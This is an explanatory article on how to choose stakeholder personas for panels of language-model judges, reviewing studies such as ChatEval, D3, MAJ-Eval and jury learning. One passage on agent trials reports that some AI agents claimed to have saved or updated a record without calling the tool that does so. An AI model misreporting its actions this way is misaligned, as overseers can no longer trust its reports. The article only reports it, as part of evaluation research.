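# Choosing stakeholder personas for panels of language-model judges

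## What a simulated stakeholder panel is

In a simulated stakeholder panel, a large language model scores the same item several times, each time in the role of a different person with a stake in it. Developers use these panels to evaluate summaries, answers and other outputs of AI systems. A doctor and a patient, for example, may need different things from the same summary. The panels appeal to developers in large part because human raters are slow and expensive, and a team that revises its system every week would have to recruit raters every week.

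### Judges and personas

Each member of the panel is an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied the use of LLM judges to evaluate chat assistants and found several biases. A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is long, or because the judge's own model wrote it.

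*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J takes an item x and any context C the designer supplies (a scoring guide, a reference text, source notes) and returns a verdict ŷ. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) sorts verdicts into pointwise scoring (a grade for one output), pairwise comparison (a choice between two) and checklists of narrower questions. Whatever the form, the judge has only x, C and the model's training to go on, so instructing it to be careful can't supply a decisive fact that is missing from all three.

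A persona is a description in the prompt that tells the model whom to judge as. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. Its prompts opened with a line of the form "You are a {age} {gender} with {education} level", followed by a hospital document and a question about it. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. The persona line therefore shifts the answer as any other sentence in the prompt would, without retraining the model. Ma and colleagues treat any resemblance to real people as something to test, rather than assuming that the model takes on the perspective of the group it is told to represent.

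Scores also vary by chance, so running the same prompt twice can produce different scores. Ma and colleagues asked each persona each question ten times and used the spread of answers. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, instead set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero.

*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes personas that the model adopts in role-playing from those that describe the user in personalisation. Panels use the role-playing kind. The paper lists the general public, the critic and the news author among the roles that researchers have given to LLM evaluators.

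A designer makes a panel by having the same backbone model judge one item under several persona prompts, usually in separate sessions. Because the panel members are all one model with different prompts, they may share its mistakes.

### A discharge summary before three judges

This case and its numbers are invented. A 71-year-old man goes home after a week in hospital with heart failure. A language model turns his ward notes into a page of plain language, which explains that his heart was pumping weakly and that fluid had collected in his lungs. The page includes the name and dose of a water tablet, instructions to weigh himself every morning and call if he feels worse, and the date of a clinic appointment. The ward notes also record that the doctors stopped the ibuprofen he had been taking for his knee, because it can make heart failure worse, but the page leaves this out.

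The developers send the page to the same backbone model three times. In every prompt, they ask for a score from 1 (unfit to send) to 5 (ready to send) and the main reason for it. The clinician prompt also contains the ward notes, which the patient and his daughter would not have.

| Persona | Opening of the prompt | Score | Main reason in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | You are a hospital doctor who discharges patients with heart failure. | 2 | The page omits the advice to stay off ibuprofen. |
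| Patient | You are a 71-year-old man with heart failure who left school at 16. | 4 | The tablets are clear, but "feels worse" is vague. |
| Family carer | You are the daughter of a man with heart failure and you manage his tablets. | 3 | There is no number to call at night or at weekends. |

The average score is 3. If the developers release any page that scores 3 or more, they will release this one, and the man may well start taking ibuprofen again. The judges' reasons were more useful here than the average. Part of the difference between the scores comes from the ward notes rather than the role. The daughter's prompt might have produced the same complaint about ibuprofen if it had included those notes.

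### The designer's four choices

Someone chose which stakeholders to include on this panel, how many to include, how to describe them and how to combine their scores. Each choice could have changed the outcome for the page.

The list starts with stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, runs or is affected by the system whose outputs the panel judges. Value sensitive design, an approach to technology that tries to account for human values throughout the design process, offers a useful way to search for them. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't but are still affected by its use. In its example, the designers of computerised medical records considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but gave too little thought to the privacy of patients,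 who are indirect stakeholders.

In the discharge case, the doctor who checks the page is a direct stakeholder. The patient could be direct or indirect. He reads the output, which makes him a direct stakeholder, but *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes indirect stakeholders as people who "never or rarely interact with the system as end-users", and that could include a man who has a printed page and has never seen the software. The receptionist who takes his worried calls is an indirect stakeholder under either definition, but the panel has no persona for her.

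A search for stakeholders can go on almost indefinitely. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. According to the 2017 survey, designers should explain why they include some groups and, just as important, why they leave out others. *Faithful by Design* shows how much these choices can matter. For a summary of a single clinical trial, it lists different needs for each group: healthcare providers need outcomes, side effects and dosing; patients need a fair comparison of risks and benefits in plain language; and payers need the main endpoints and their statistical significance. A panel without a payer would have no member whose role involves checking that the endpoints are reported correctly.

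The persona's description comes next. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) analysed 83 prompts that designers use to create user personas and found 150 pieces of persona information in them, of which 78 (52%) were demographic. Age and gender are easy to write down, but a model can infer little from them about what a carer needs from a discharge page.

Even when the facts about a persona stay fixed, their wording affects the result. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) drew on 47 earlier papers to identify three ways of assigning a role, which were direct ("You are a..."), third person ("Think of a...") and a short interview in which the persona states its identity. On five open-source models, they tested each format with three ways of signalling race and gender, which were a name such as "Ms. Garcia", a plain description such as "a Hispanic woman", and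 a form-like label such as "a person of gender female". The interview format and the use of names produced fewer stereotyped self-descriptions and answers closer to those of real survey respondents. Some portrayals were crude, with up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas written in a language other than English even though every prompt was in English. The experiment gives designers a reason to try more than one wording before they trust a score, but it does not show which format suits a clinician judge, because none of the tasks involved judging anyone's work.

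Friedman and colleagues raised a related worry long before anyone prompted a model this way. A persona's attributes must fit together socially, which pulls the persona towards stereotype. Real people also belong to several groups at once (the daughter in the example might also be a nurse), so Friedman and colleagues let one persona represent several stakeholder groups in their own practice.

Adding a judge to the panel does not necessarily uncover another fault. Suppose the developers add a hospital pharmacist, whose prompt includes the ward notes, and this judge gives the page a 2. The average falls to 2.75 and the page is not released. If the pharmacist's reason is a dangerous dose that the other three missed, the panel has found a second fault. If the reason is the ibuprofen omission again, the panel has only counted the same fault twice. The survey by You and colleagues applies a similar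 distinction when selecting systems to include. Judges that independently repeat the same overall scoring under new persona names do not qualify as collaborating.

That leaves the rule of combination, or aggregation. You and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- In a sequential arrangement one judge works on what another has produced. A first judge might extract all the medicines from the ward notes and a second might score the page against that list, in which case an error in the list spoils everything after it.
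- In a reciprocal arrangement the judges read one another's reasons and may revise their scores, as in the debates of ChatEval and MAJ-Eval, two systems that later sections describe. The danger is that the judges converge and a well-founded minority objection disappears.
- In a parallel arrangement the judges work alone and a fixed rule merges their scores. The discharge panel is of this type.

The choice of rule can change the result even with three scores. The plain average of 2, 4 and 3 is 3, which passes. Giving half the weight to the clinician and a quarter to each of the others lowers the result to 2.75, which fails. Taking the lowest score gives 2, which also fails. Value sensitive design has a procedure with a similar effect, which Friedman and colleagues call value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object (the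 dams), then favour the remaining options that many people like (the flows). If a score of 2 counts as a strong objection, the page is discarded, however much the patient likes it.

### Knowledge, interests and normative views

A role name such as "clinician" doesn't specify how much of a clinician the model should reproduce. A real clinician has knowledge, such as the fact that ibuprofen can worsen heart failure. She has interests, such as avoiding phone calls from confused families. She also has normative views, which are judgments about what is acceptable or ought to be done. Two cardiologists with identical knowledge of the odds can disagree about whether a plain-language page should tell a man how likely he is to die within five years. Friedman, Kahn and Borning rely on the same distinction when they insist that facts alone do not entail values. The interview method in the 2017 survey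 elicits normative views by asking people whether a feature of a technology is "all right or not all right", and why.

A model may do well on one of these and badly on another. Ma and colleagues compared patient personas run on four models with 99 people who read the same discharge summaries. The personas came closer to the human answers on questions of fact, such as the diagnosis, than on questions about how clear or difficult the text felt. They also chose "I don't know" less often than the people did. How clear a text feels is not a normative view, so the study did not test those views. It is still relevant to the invented patient's score of 4, because a simulated patient who is rarely unsure will tend to make a page look clearer than it is.

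Medical knowledge is also a poor guide to another person's interests. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026) asked 8 paediatric cardiologists and 10 parents of heart patients to rate summaries of intensive-care notes. The physicians rated the summaries' helpfulness to a family at 2.97 out of 4 on average, while the parents' averages on three questions about helpfulness ranged from 3.25 to 3.36. The study was small, and the parents were reading about other people's children, which may have made them easier to please. Still, it is a reason for caution about designs like that of *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025), in which 12 medical experts rated whether simplified cardiology summaries were comprehensible for patients. The same caution applies to a simulated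 panel that asks only a clinician persona about readability.

### What a persona is for

The patient prompt in the example could serve any of three purposes, and each purpose requires a different test of whether the prompt works.

A persona may be on the panel to represent a criterion. In the January 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues argue that a judge that must assess every dimension of quality in one pass gives coarse scores that miss specific faults. Splitting the work helps, and "patient" is then a convenient name for the readability criterion. The developers could replace the persona with an instruction to check whether someone who left school at 16 would understand the page, without losing anything they wanted. Either version can be tested by checking whether the judge finds unreadable passages.

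The prompt may instead stand in for a group of people, such as patients. The developers then want the score that actual patients would give, including their mistakes and the range of their disagreement. Only data from patients can show whether the prompt produces that score. Experiments by Lutz and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues test personas in this way.

The last possibility is that the persona only adds variation. Yu describes evaluations that pool several judges or prompts so that their individual errors average out, as when one judge is too harsh on long answers and another is too lenient. For this purpose, the simulated patient's prompt has to lead to different errors from those of the other judges, because averaging cannot remove an error that they all make. It hardly matters whether the simulated patient resembles a real one.

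Confusion starts when a designer tests for one purpose and claims success at another. For example, if a patient persona reliably catches jargon, that is evidence that it can apply a criterion, but not that patients would agree with its scores.

### Measures of agreement

Most of these tests compare two or more sets of scores, and researchers mainly use three statistics to do this. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters assign the same category, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones.

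The three measures can give very different impressions of the same judge. Yu cites Spearman correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between GPT-4's judgments and aggregate human preferences on two chat benchmarks. But a judge that scores every page one point too high has a perfect Spearman correlation with the human raters and never gives the same score as they do. Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a persona and a real nurse each pass 80% of pages and agree on 84% of them. Chance alone would give 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

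Alpha also depends on whose scores are included. Han and colleagues report an alpha of 0.69 for their physicians and 0.75 for their parents, and call both moderate. Each figure measures agreement within one group, and the two groups still differed on how helpful the summaries were.

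## The case for choosing roles by the criteria they cover

If a judge that must assess everything in one pass tends to miss specific faults, as You and colleagues argue, a panel should divide the work. In the discharge example, developers who had used only the patient prompt would not have learned that the phone number was missing. The designer should pick roles that each cover a criterion the others neglect and that together leave as little as possible unexamined.

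The idea has a simple formal version. Let D be the set of evaluation dimensions that matter for an item, and let Dᵢ be the dimensions that role i takes up. The coverage of a panel with k roles is then

coverage = |(D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ) ∩ D| / |D|

Suppose five dimensions matter on the discharge page: medicines, readability, warning signs, contact details, and whether a family that speaks little English can use it. The clinician judges medicines, the patient judges readability and warning signs, and the carer judges readability and contact details. Together they cover four of the five dimensions, or 80%. Adding a pharmacist who looks only at medicines leaves coverage at 80%, while adding an interpreter raises it to 100%. The value of a new role therefore depends on which roles are already on the panel.

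A persona on such a panel doesn't have to resemble anyone. The best argument for using one instead of a plain checklist is that readers want things a designer would not think to list. *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a report about a famous athlete. Casual fans want statistics and comparisons with other players, while die-hard fans want deeper analysis. Naming the reader in the prompt may lead the model to consider these wishes without anyone listing them.

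If this view is right, a second judge with the same role should add little, and removing a role should harm the panel's judgments most on the criterion that role covered. Experiments since 2023 bear on both predictions, though not all were designed to test them.

### Static and dynamic roles

Researchers used to score machine-written summaries mainly with measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. Wu and colleagues show two summaries of the same CNN story that score similarly on both measures, although one is plainly worse. In their alternative, DRPE, one model, a version of GPT-3, plays all seven roles on a panel.

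The designers wrote three static roles by hand and used them for every article. The General Public wants updates on the story, the Critic checks for fluent and clear writing, and the News Author checks the summary against the original article. The other four roles are dynamic, so the model reads the text and proposes types of people who might read it. One prompt asks for general types. For a story about an FBI reward in a missing-person case, the model proposed politicians, academics and law enforcement. Another prompt sorts readers by how much they already know, and for the same story the model proposed the missing woman's family and the residents of Nevada.

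Some of the proposed readers overlap, so DRPE removes near-duplicates. A program turns each role's name and description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups similar roles, and keeps the role closest to the centre of each group. The panel then covers each distinct kind of reader with one role.

Each role then compares a candidate summary with a reference summary, votes for one and gives a reason. The candidate's score is the sum of the votes in its favour, each weighted by the model's confidence:

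score = Σⱼ 1(role j votes for the candidate) × Pⱼ

Here Pⱼ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. If five of the seven roles each preferred the candidate with a confidence of 0.8, the score would be 4.

Wu and colleagues compared these scores with human judgments on three sets of news summaries. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. They also removed parts of the system one at a time.

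| Version | CNN stories | BBC stories | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no roles | 0.713 | 0.692 | 0.503 |
| Full panel | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.683 |
| Without the removal of similar roles | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.665 |
| Without dynamic roles | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| Without static roles | 0.734 | 0.711 | 0.604 |

The last two rows are the most informative. In SummEval, experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which are close to what the Critic and the News Author check. Removing the static roles there lowered the score by 0.079, while removing the dynamic ones lowered it by only 0.014. For the CNN stories, people had picked the best and worst of three summaries, and Wu and colleagues prepared the BBC data in a similar way. On those two sets, removing either kind of role lowered the score by between 0.07 and 0.08. So the dynamic roles helped much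 more where people had judged by their own criteria than where experts had worked from a fixed list, as the coverage view predicts. The evidence is thin, because removing roles also removes votes, and the table has no margins of error.

The correlation peaked at four dynamic roles on the CNN stories, and using six brought no improvement on the BBC stories either.

Dynamic roles can also introduce preferences that are not criteria of quality. For an article about Amber Heard's first interview after her court case against Johnny Depp, the model proposed fans of each of them, along with readers interested in celebrity gossip and in the legal system. Six of the seven roles chose the fuller summary. The Depp fan chose the other one, saying that such fans might not like how Heard came across. A real reader might plausibly have that preference, but a news editor is unlikely to want it to lower a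 summary's score. When a model invents readers for an item, someone therefore has to decide which of their preferences should count.

A later system, described in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024), separates the role from the criterion. It evaluates plain-language descriptions of computer code, and its prompt has one slot for a role (code reviewer, original author, editor or systems analyst) and another for a criterion such as fluency or consistency. Each role judges one criterion at a time. Because the slots are separate, a designer can change the role while keeping the criterion fixed, and so test whether the role adds anything beyond the criterion.

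### The same-role test

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the prediction about duplicate roles. Its judges ran on GPT-3.5, had role descriptions modelled on those of Wu and colleagues, and debated each other. The test used 80 open-ended questions, each with two answers from different chatbots, and took the majority choice of three human annotators as the correct verdict.

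In a study by Chan and colleagues, a single judge matched the human majority on 53.8% of the questions. Two judges with different roles, who spoke in turn for two rounds, matched it on 60%. When both judges had the same role of "Annotator" and everything else was unchanged, they matched it on 53.8%, no better than the single judge. Cohen's kappa was 0.27 for the single judge, 0.33 for the pair with different roles and 0.25 for the pair with the same role. Chan and colleagues conclude from these results that diverse roles are essential.

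The result fits the coverage view, but it is small and has other explanations. The gap between 53.8% and 60% is five questions out of 80. With GPT-4 as the backbone, the mixed panel outscored a single judge by two questions. Chan and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so two judges with identical prompts would give almost identical opening answers and have little to debate. Any difference between the prompts might have helped, whether or not it directed a judge to a neglected criterion.

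The wording of the roles makes that explanation more likely. Chan and colleagues kept phrases written for news summaries. The General Public prompt describes someone "looking for updates on the investigation", although the questions were about matters such as how to deal with stress. The Critic's prompt includes an instruction to question the other judges' verdicts, which is more a rule for debating than a dimension of quality. A fairer test of coverage would compare roles that fit the task with equally varied roles that are irrelevant to it.

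Results were also mixed on a second benchmark, where human raters had scored chatbot replies on four qualities. With GPT-4, moving from one judge to a panel raised the Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.532 to 0.630 for naturalness but lowered it from 0.774 to 0.722 for groundedness, the use of the facts supplied. With GPT-3.5, the correlation fell for naturalness and coherence and rose for engagingness and groundedness. Because a panel can improve on one criterion and get worse on another, an average over all of them hides the loss.

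### Panels picked by hand

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) chose their roles more deliberately in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*. D3 works like a courtroom. Advocates argue for each of two answers, a judge scores the arguments, and five jurors read the transcript and vote. GPT-4-Turbo plays every part. The jurors are a technology entrepreneur, a social worker, a middle-aged business owner, a young environmental activist and a retired ethics professor. Each represents a concern, for example fairness and vulnerable people for the social worker, and practicality and cost for the business owner.

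On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat questions, five jurors without personas agreed with human preferences 81.3% of the time, and five with personas 85.1%. The personas helped mainly on questions that called for judgment. They raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.9% on writing, reasoning, ethics and role-play, but only from 80.1% to 80.6% on coding, mathematics and factual questions. This would make sense if a role gives a juror a consideration to apply, because the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on who checks it. The absolute accuracy figures need some caution, since both category scores with personas are well below the 85.1% reported for the whole benchmark, and the paper does not explain the difference.

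Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which personas they picked. They wrote a pool of 50, from fields including law, medicine, education and business, and drew ten random sets of five. The random sets averaged 85.9% on 120 questions, against 86.1% for the chosen five and 82.7% for jurors with no persona. They took this as evidence that the system is robust and that diversity matters more than the identity of any persona. The result is a problem for choosing roles by their criteria, because the chosen five scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than the random sets. One possible explanation is that five random professions usually cover several concerns anyway, and another is that general chat questions seldom need a specialist. Nothing in MT-Bench resembles the ibuprofen omission, which only a judge with the right notes and the right concern would catch.

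On average, any two of the five chosen jurors cast the same vote 89.5% of the time, with agreement ranging from 87% to 92% depending on the pair. Harrasse and colleagues take this to show that the personas complement one another without contradicting one another. But such high agreement could also mean that the personas are redundant and that five jurors add little to the judgment of one.

On the votes, some arithmetic supports the rival reading. A single juror with a persona was right 74.8% of the time. Two such jurors choosing between two answers would agree in about 62% of cases (0.748² + 0.252²) if their mistakes were unrelated. Even jurors who were each right 85% of the time would then agree in only about 75% of cases. Agreement of 89.5% therefore means that the jurors made many of the same mistakes. A later section explains the effective number of votes, which measures such overlap.

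The high agreement also makes the size of D3's gains hard to explain. When five jurors disagree this rarely, a majority vote can beat the average juror by at most 7 points, yet reported accuracy rose by 10.3 points from one juror with a persona to five. The figures may come from different questions. Or the single jurors may have worked without the advocates' arguments, since one juror with no persona scored 72.5%, the same as the paper's baseline of a lone judge with no debate.

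The jurors' written reasons give the complementary reading more support. Harrasse and colleagues measured how similar the rationales were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same. Similarity averaged 0.67 among jurors without personas and 0.31 among jurors with them. Five jurors who reach the same verdict for different reasons could still be useful to a developer who wants a list of faults. But a persona also changes vocabulary, and a social worker who writes about "communities" may be describing the same flaw that the entrepreneur calls poor "user focus". Settling the matter would require counting the distinct, genuine faults that each juror found.

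Other designers leave the choice of roles to specialists in the field. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes that human experts write the juror personas before testing begins, together with adversarial scenarios, scoring guidelines and audit rules. Software then reuses this material on every new version of an AI agent, a system that calls tools and acts over many turns. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes that software, in which several juror personas examine the same record of an agent's behaviour. A further step checks whether they disagree and can call for a new vote. The argument for several jurors is that a single judge can hide conflicts between considerations by merging them into one score.

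The trials in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, which covered 23,500 agent turns in finance, healthcare and code generation, suggest that a panel does not need a persona for a dimension that a program can check. Some agents claimed to have saved or updated a record without calling the tool that does so. A program can detect this by comparing the claim with the log, and Bousetouane keeps such findings separate from the jurors' subjective scores. In the discharge example, the developers could compare the two lists of medicines by program and use the personas for questions that call for judgment, such as whether "feels worse" is clear enough.

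### Personas drawn from research papers

When researchers handpick roles, the same role name can cover different criteria. One team's "teacher" may look for correct grammar while another's looks for student engagement, so neither team can reproduce the other's results. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*. Their system, MAJ-Eval, takes its criteria from published research about the people the roles represent.

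A researcher begins by collecting papers. Chen and colleagues looked for qualitative studies cited by the paper that introduced each dataset, then searched Google Scholar for recent work using task keywords and the phrase "qualitative interview". They chose three papers for questions about children's stories and two for summaries of medical research.

A language model reads each paper and extracts a list of tuples:

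s = (n, c, V)

Each tuple contains the stakeholder's name (n), a short description (c), and a set of evaluation dimensions, each paired with its evidence (V). One dimension for parents is that questions should stimulate creativity and curiosity more than factual recall. The evidence is a passage from an interview study in which most of the parents found current AI tools "silly".

The model then groups similar stakeholders and merges dimensions that are nearly the same. Developers of educational technology and AI developers, for instance, become one group of system developers. Each remaining dimension becomes a persona with five parts: demographic details, the evaluation dimension, a specialty, psychological traits and social relationships. One of the teachers is a 27-year-old who prefers simple "what" questions, and one of the children is a curious four-year-old from Seattle. The model takes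 each persona's dimension from the papers and makes up the name, age and temperament.

Every persona first scores the item alone. The personas then debate within their groups, teachers with teachers and parents with parents, while a coordinating model chooses who speaks next. The debate ends when no persona has more comments or when it reaches a limit on rounds. Another model summarises the feedback and averages the groups' final scores. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $0.42 per task with two source papers and four groups.

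In one example, human experts gave an average score of 4.56 out of 5 to the story question "what do you use to cut hay?" and its answer, "a mower". The teacher who likes simple questions gave the pair 5, and two colleagues gave it 4 because they wanted proper capitalisation and a follow-up question, so the group's average was 4.33. ChatEval gave it 3, and its two roles, General Public and Critic, produced the same explanation word for word, so the second role added no coverage in this case.

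### The results of MAJ-Eval

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 70 question-and-answer pairs for children aged three to six and on 102 summaries of medical studies. Experts had already rated every item on four dimensions. The researchers compared the system with ChatEval and with G-Eval, which has a single model follow written steps to score set criteria. The table gives Spearman correlations between each method's scores and the experts' ratings of overall quality.

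| Method | Backbone model | Story questions | Medical summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| ChatEval | GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| G-Eval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ChatEval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MAJ-Eval, one-line roles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| MAJ-Eval, detailed personas | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| G-Eval | Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 0.20 |
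| ChatEval | Qwen3-235B | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| MAJ-Eval, one-line roles | Qwen3-235B | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| MAJ-Eval, detailed personas | Qwen3-235B | 0.43 | 0.39 |

MAJ-Eval with detailed personas came first on both tasks, although the correlations are moderate at best. (For Claude on the medical summaries, the paper's main results give 0.39 instead of 0.40.) The samples are also small, and with 70 items, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.63.

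The advantage was greatest on specialised dimensions. On whether a question suited young children, MAJ-Eval with Claude reached 0.40, compared with 0.20 for G-Eval with the same model. On grammar, MAJ-Eval reached only 0.14, compared with 0.32 for ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap. On whether medical summaries named the right patients, treatment and outcome, it reached 0.21, compared with 0.31 for G-Eval with GPT-4. Chen and colleagues suggest that personas with educational priorities pay less attention to surface correctness, and they recommend simpler methods for checking it. A panel made up only of specialists can therefore miss ordinary criteria such as grammar.

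The comparison with ChatEval may overstate MAJ-Eval's advantage. ChatEval's prompt was made for comparing two answers, and Chen and colleagues kept that layout when they had only one item to score. In both of the examples they print, about half of the ChatEval judges' explanation is criticism of the second assistant for providing nothing, which leaves less room to evaluate the actual item.

The rows for one-line roles are a better test of the personas. Here Chen and colleagues replaced each detailed persona with a sentence such as "You are a preschool teacher who often reads books to your students." On the story questions, the detail raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.47 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.43 for Qwen. One-line roles already did much better than G-Eval there, so most of the improvement came from something other than the detail, perhaps the choice of relevant stakeholders,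 the debate or the number of judges. Detail mattered more for the medical summaries, where it raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.40 with Claude and from 0.24 to 0.39 with Qwen. A model can probably guess from the job title what a preschool teacher cares about, but it may need to be told that clinicians want to know whether the patients in a study resemble their own.

Even so, the test does not show which part of the detailed persona produced the result. According to the coverage view, it was the evaluation dimension, but the full persona also added an age, a personality and a set of relationships. A third condition with the dimension but no invented person would have separated the dimension's effect from that of the personal details.

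After debate, 15 of the 20 stakeholder groups across both tasks and both models moved closer to the expert ratings. Agreement within groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose in every Claude group (from 0.61 to 0.86 among the medical researchers, for example) but fell or stayed the same in the Qwen groups. A later section discusses whether such convergence suppresses justified objections.

The language researchers on the story task were one of the groups whose scores moved away from the experts'. Their first scores had followed the task description closely, but in the debate they began to consider vocabulary and how well a question supports a child's reasoning. The experts had not rated those qualities, so considering them could only lower the correlation. This is a problem for the whole method of testing, because a coverage panel is mainly meant to notice what others neglect, and a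 fifth concern, however sound, can't improve its match with four fixed ratings.

### Criteria without representation

These results do not show that MAJ-Eval simulates teachers, parents and children well, because Chen and colleagues compared every group with the same expert ratings, and no parent or child had rated the 70 pairs.

With Claude, the correlations with the experts' ranking for overall quality were moderate, at 0.47 for teachers, 0.45 for educational experts, 0.42 for AI developers and 0.41 for both parents and children. The simulated small children therefore matched the experts as closely as the simulated parents did, and almost as closely as the simulated AI developers. Real four-year-olds would be unlikely to manage that, or to assess whether a question is educationally appropriate, on which the "children" reached 0.35. Similarly, in the medical task, the "public health consumers"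 reached 0.35, slightly above one of the groups of clinicians, at 0.32. The groups differed more with Qwen, where the "children" reached 0.31 and the "parents" 0.40, but these correlations also measured agreement with the experts.

A faithful parent persona might well have done worse on this test. In the study by Han and colleagues, real parents found clinical summaries more helpful than physicians expected. If parents and experts differ in that way about story questions, a persona that agrees with the experts is a poor stand-in for a parent. The correlations do show that the criteria attached to the "parents" and "children" were useful for predicting an expert's rating, which may be enough for a developer who wants criteria. Chen and colleagues point out that few datasets contain ratings from several kinds of stakeholder, and they call for more.

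Some of the criteria came from the task description rather than from stakeholders. The prompt that extracts dimensions includes this description, according to which parents want questions grounded in the story that introduce common knowledge from the real world. One of the dimensions extracted for parents matches this almost exactly, and the evidence recorded for it is the task description itself. The experts' ratings included the same requirement. G-Eval and ChatEval also received the description, so this does not explain MAJ-Eval's lead over them. But a persona can appear to draw on research about parents when its criteria come from the researcher's own instructions.

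The researcher also chooses the papers. Chen and colleagues selected theirs for recency, relevance and "resource considerations". All three papers for the story task share at least two authors with MAJ-Eval, as does the paper that introduced the story dataset. There is nothing improper about this, since people know their own field best, but another team would probably have found other papers and so created different parent personas. A search for interview studies also favours groups that researchers have already interviewed. In the coverage formula, the papers determine D, the list of dimensions that matter, so a panel can score 100% even if D omits something important. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the process with a different set of papers, which would have shown how much the panel depends on the selection.

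## The case for choosing personas to match real raters

A designer who wants to know what parents think of a story question needs personas that score it as real parents would. The MAJ-Eval study did not test whether its personas match real raters in this way. When a panel is meant to forecast how identifiable people would judge an item, each persona should be chosen for how well it predicts their ratings.

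The designer first has to name the groups of people the panel should represent and their proportions, then choose personas to match, much as a pollster draws a sample. The designer then has to compare the personas' scores with real ones, and comparing averages is not enough. If half of all patients would give the discharge page a 5 and the other half a 3, a patient persona that always returns 4 has the right average but hides the half who struggled with the page.

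### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which studies the detection of toxic comments online, lets a designer specify whose judgments count without prompting a persona. A conventional classifier learns from the majority label on each comment, so the views of smaller groups are lost before training starts. The loss can be large, since annotators in the paper's dataset disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all. The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators.

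In jury learning, the designer specifies the characteristics of each juror on a jury of 12 by default. The system predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, using the comment's text and the annotator's groups and past ratings. It then randomly draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. If five juries averaged 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 3.6 on the scale from 0 to 4, the verdict would be 1.4, and the one unusually high average would not raise it. The more the juries' averages differ, the more the verdict depends on which members of a group are drawn.

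Every juror is a model of a real annotator. A seat reserved for a Black woman goes to a model of one of the Black women who rated comments, and the next draw may select another who disagrees with her. The prompt "You are a Black woman" is not based on a particular person's ratings, so the language model fills in whatever it associates with the description.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary people found among the dataset's annotators, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier, but 0.62 is still a large error for any one juror. Taking the median of many juries reduces the effect of errors about a few people,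 but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it helps less when the model is wrong about most of them in the same way.

The method also can't represent groups that are missing from the data. If a group has too few annotators, the software won't add it to the panel and reports that the designer needs to collect more ratings. A persona prompt has no such check, which makes it convenient but its failures harder to notice.

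### What demographic prompts do to a judge

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether giving a judge a demographic description brings its ratings closer to those of the group described. The study used 7,210 English texts that people had rated on five-point scales: tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness. The 971 annotators had reported their gender, age, race and education, so the researchers could work out how each group had rated each text.

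They tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. For each text, they recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five answers, first with no description of the rater and then with a description such as gender, or gender and race.

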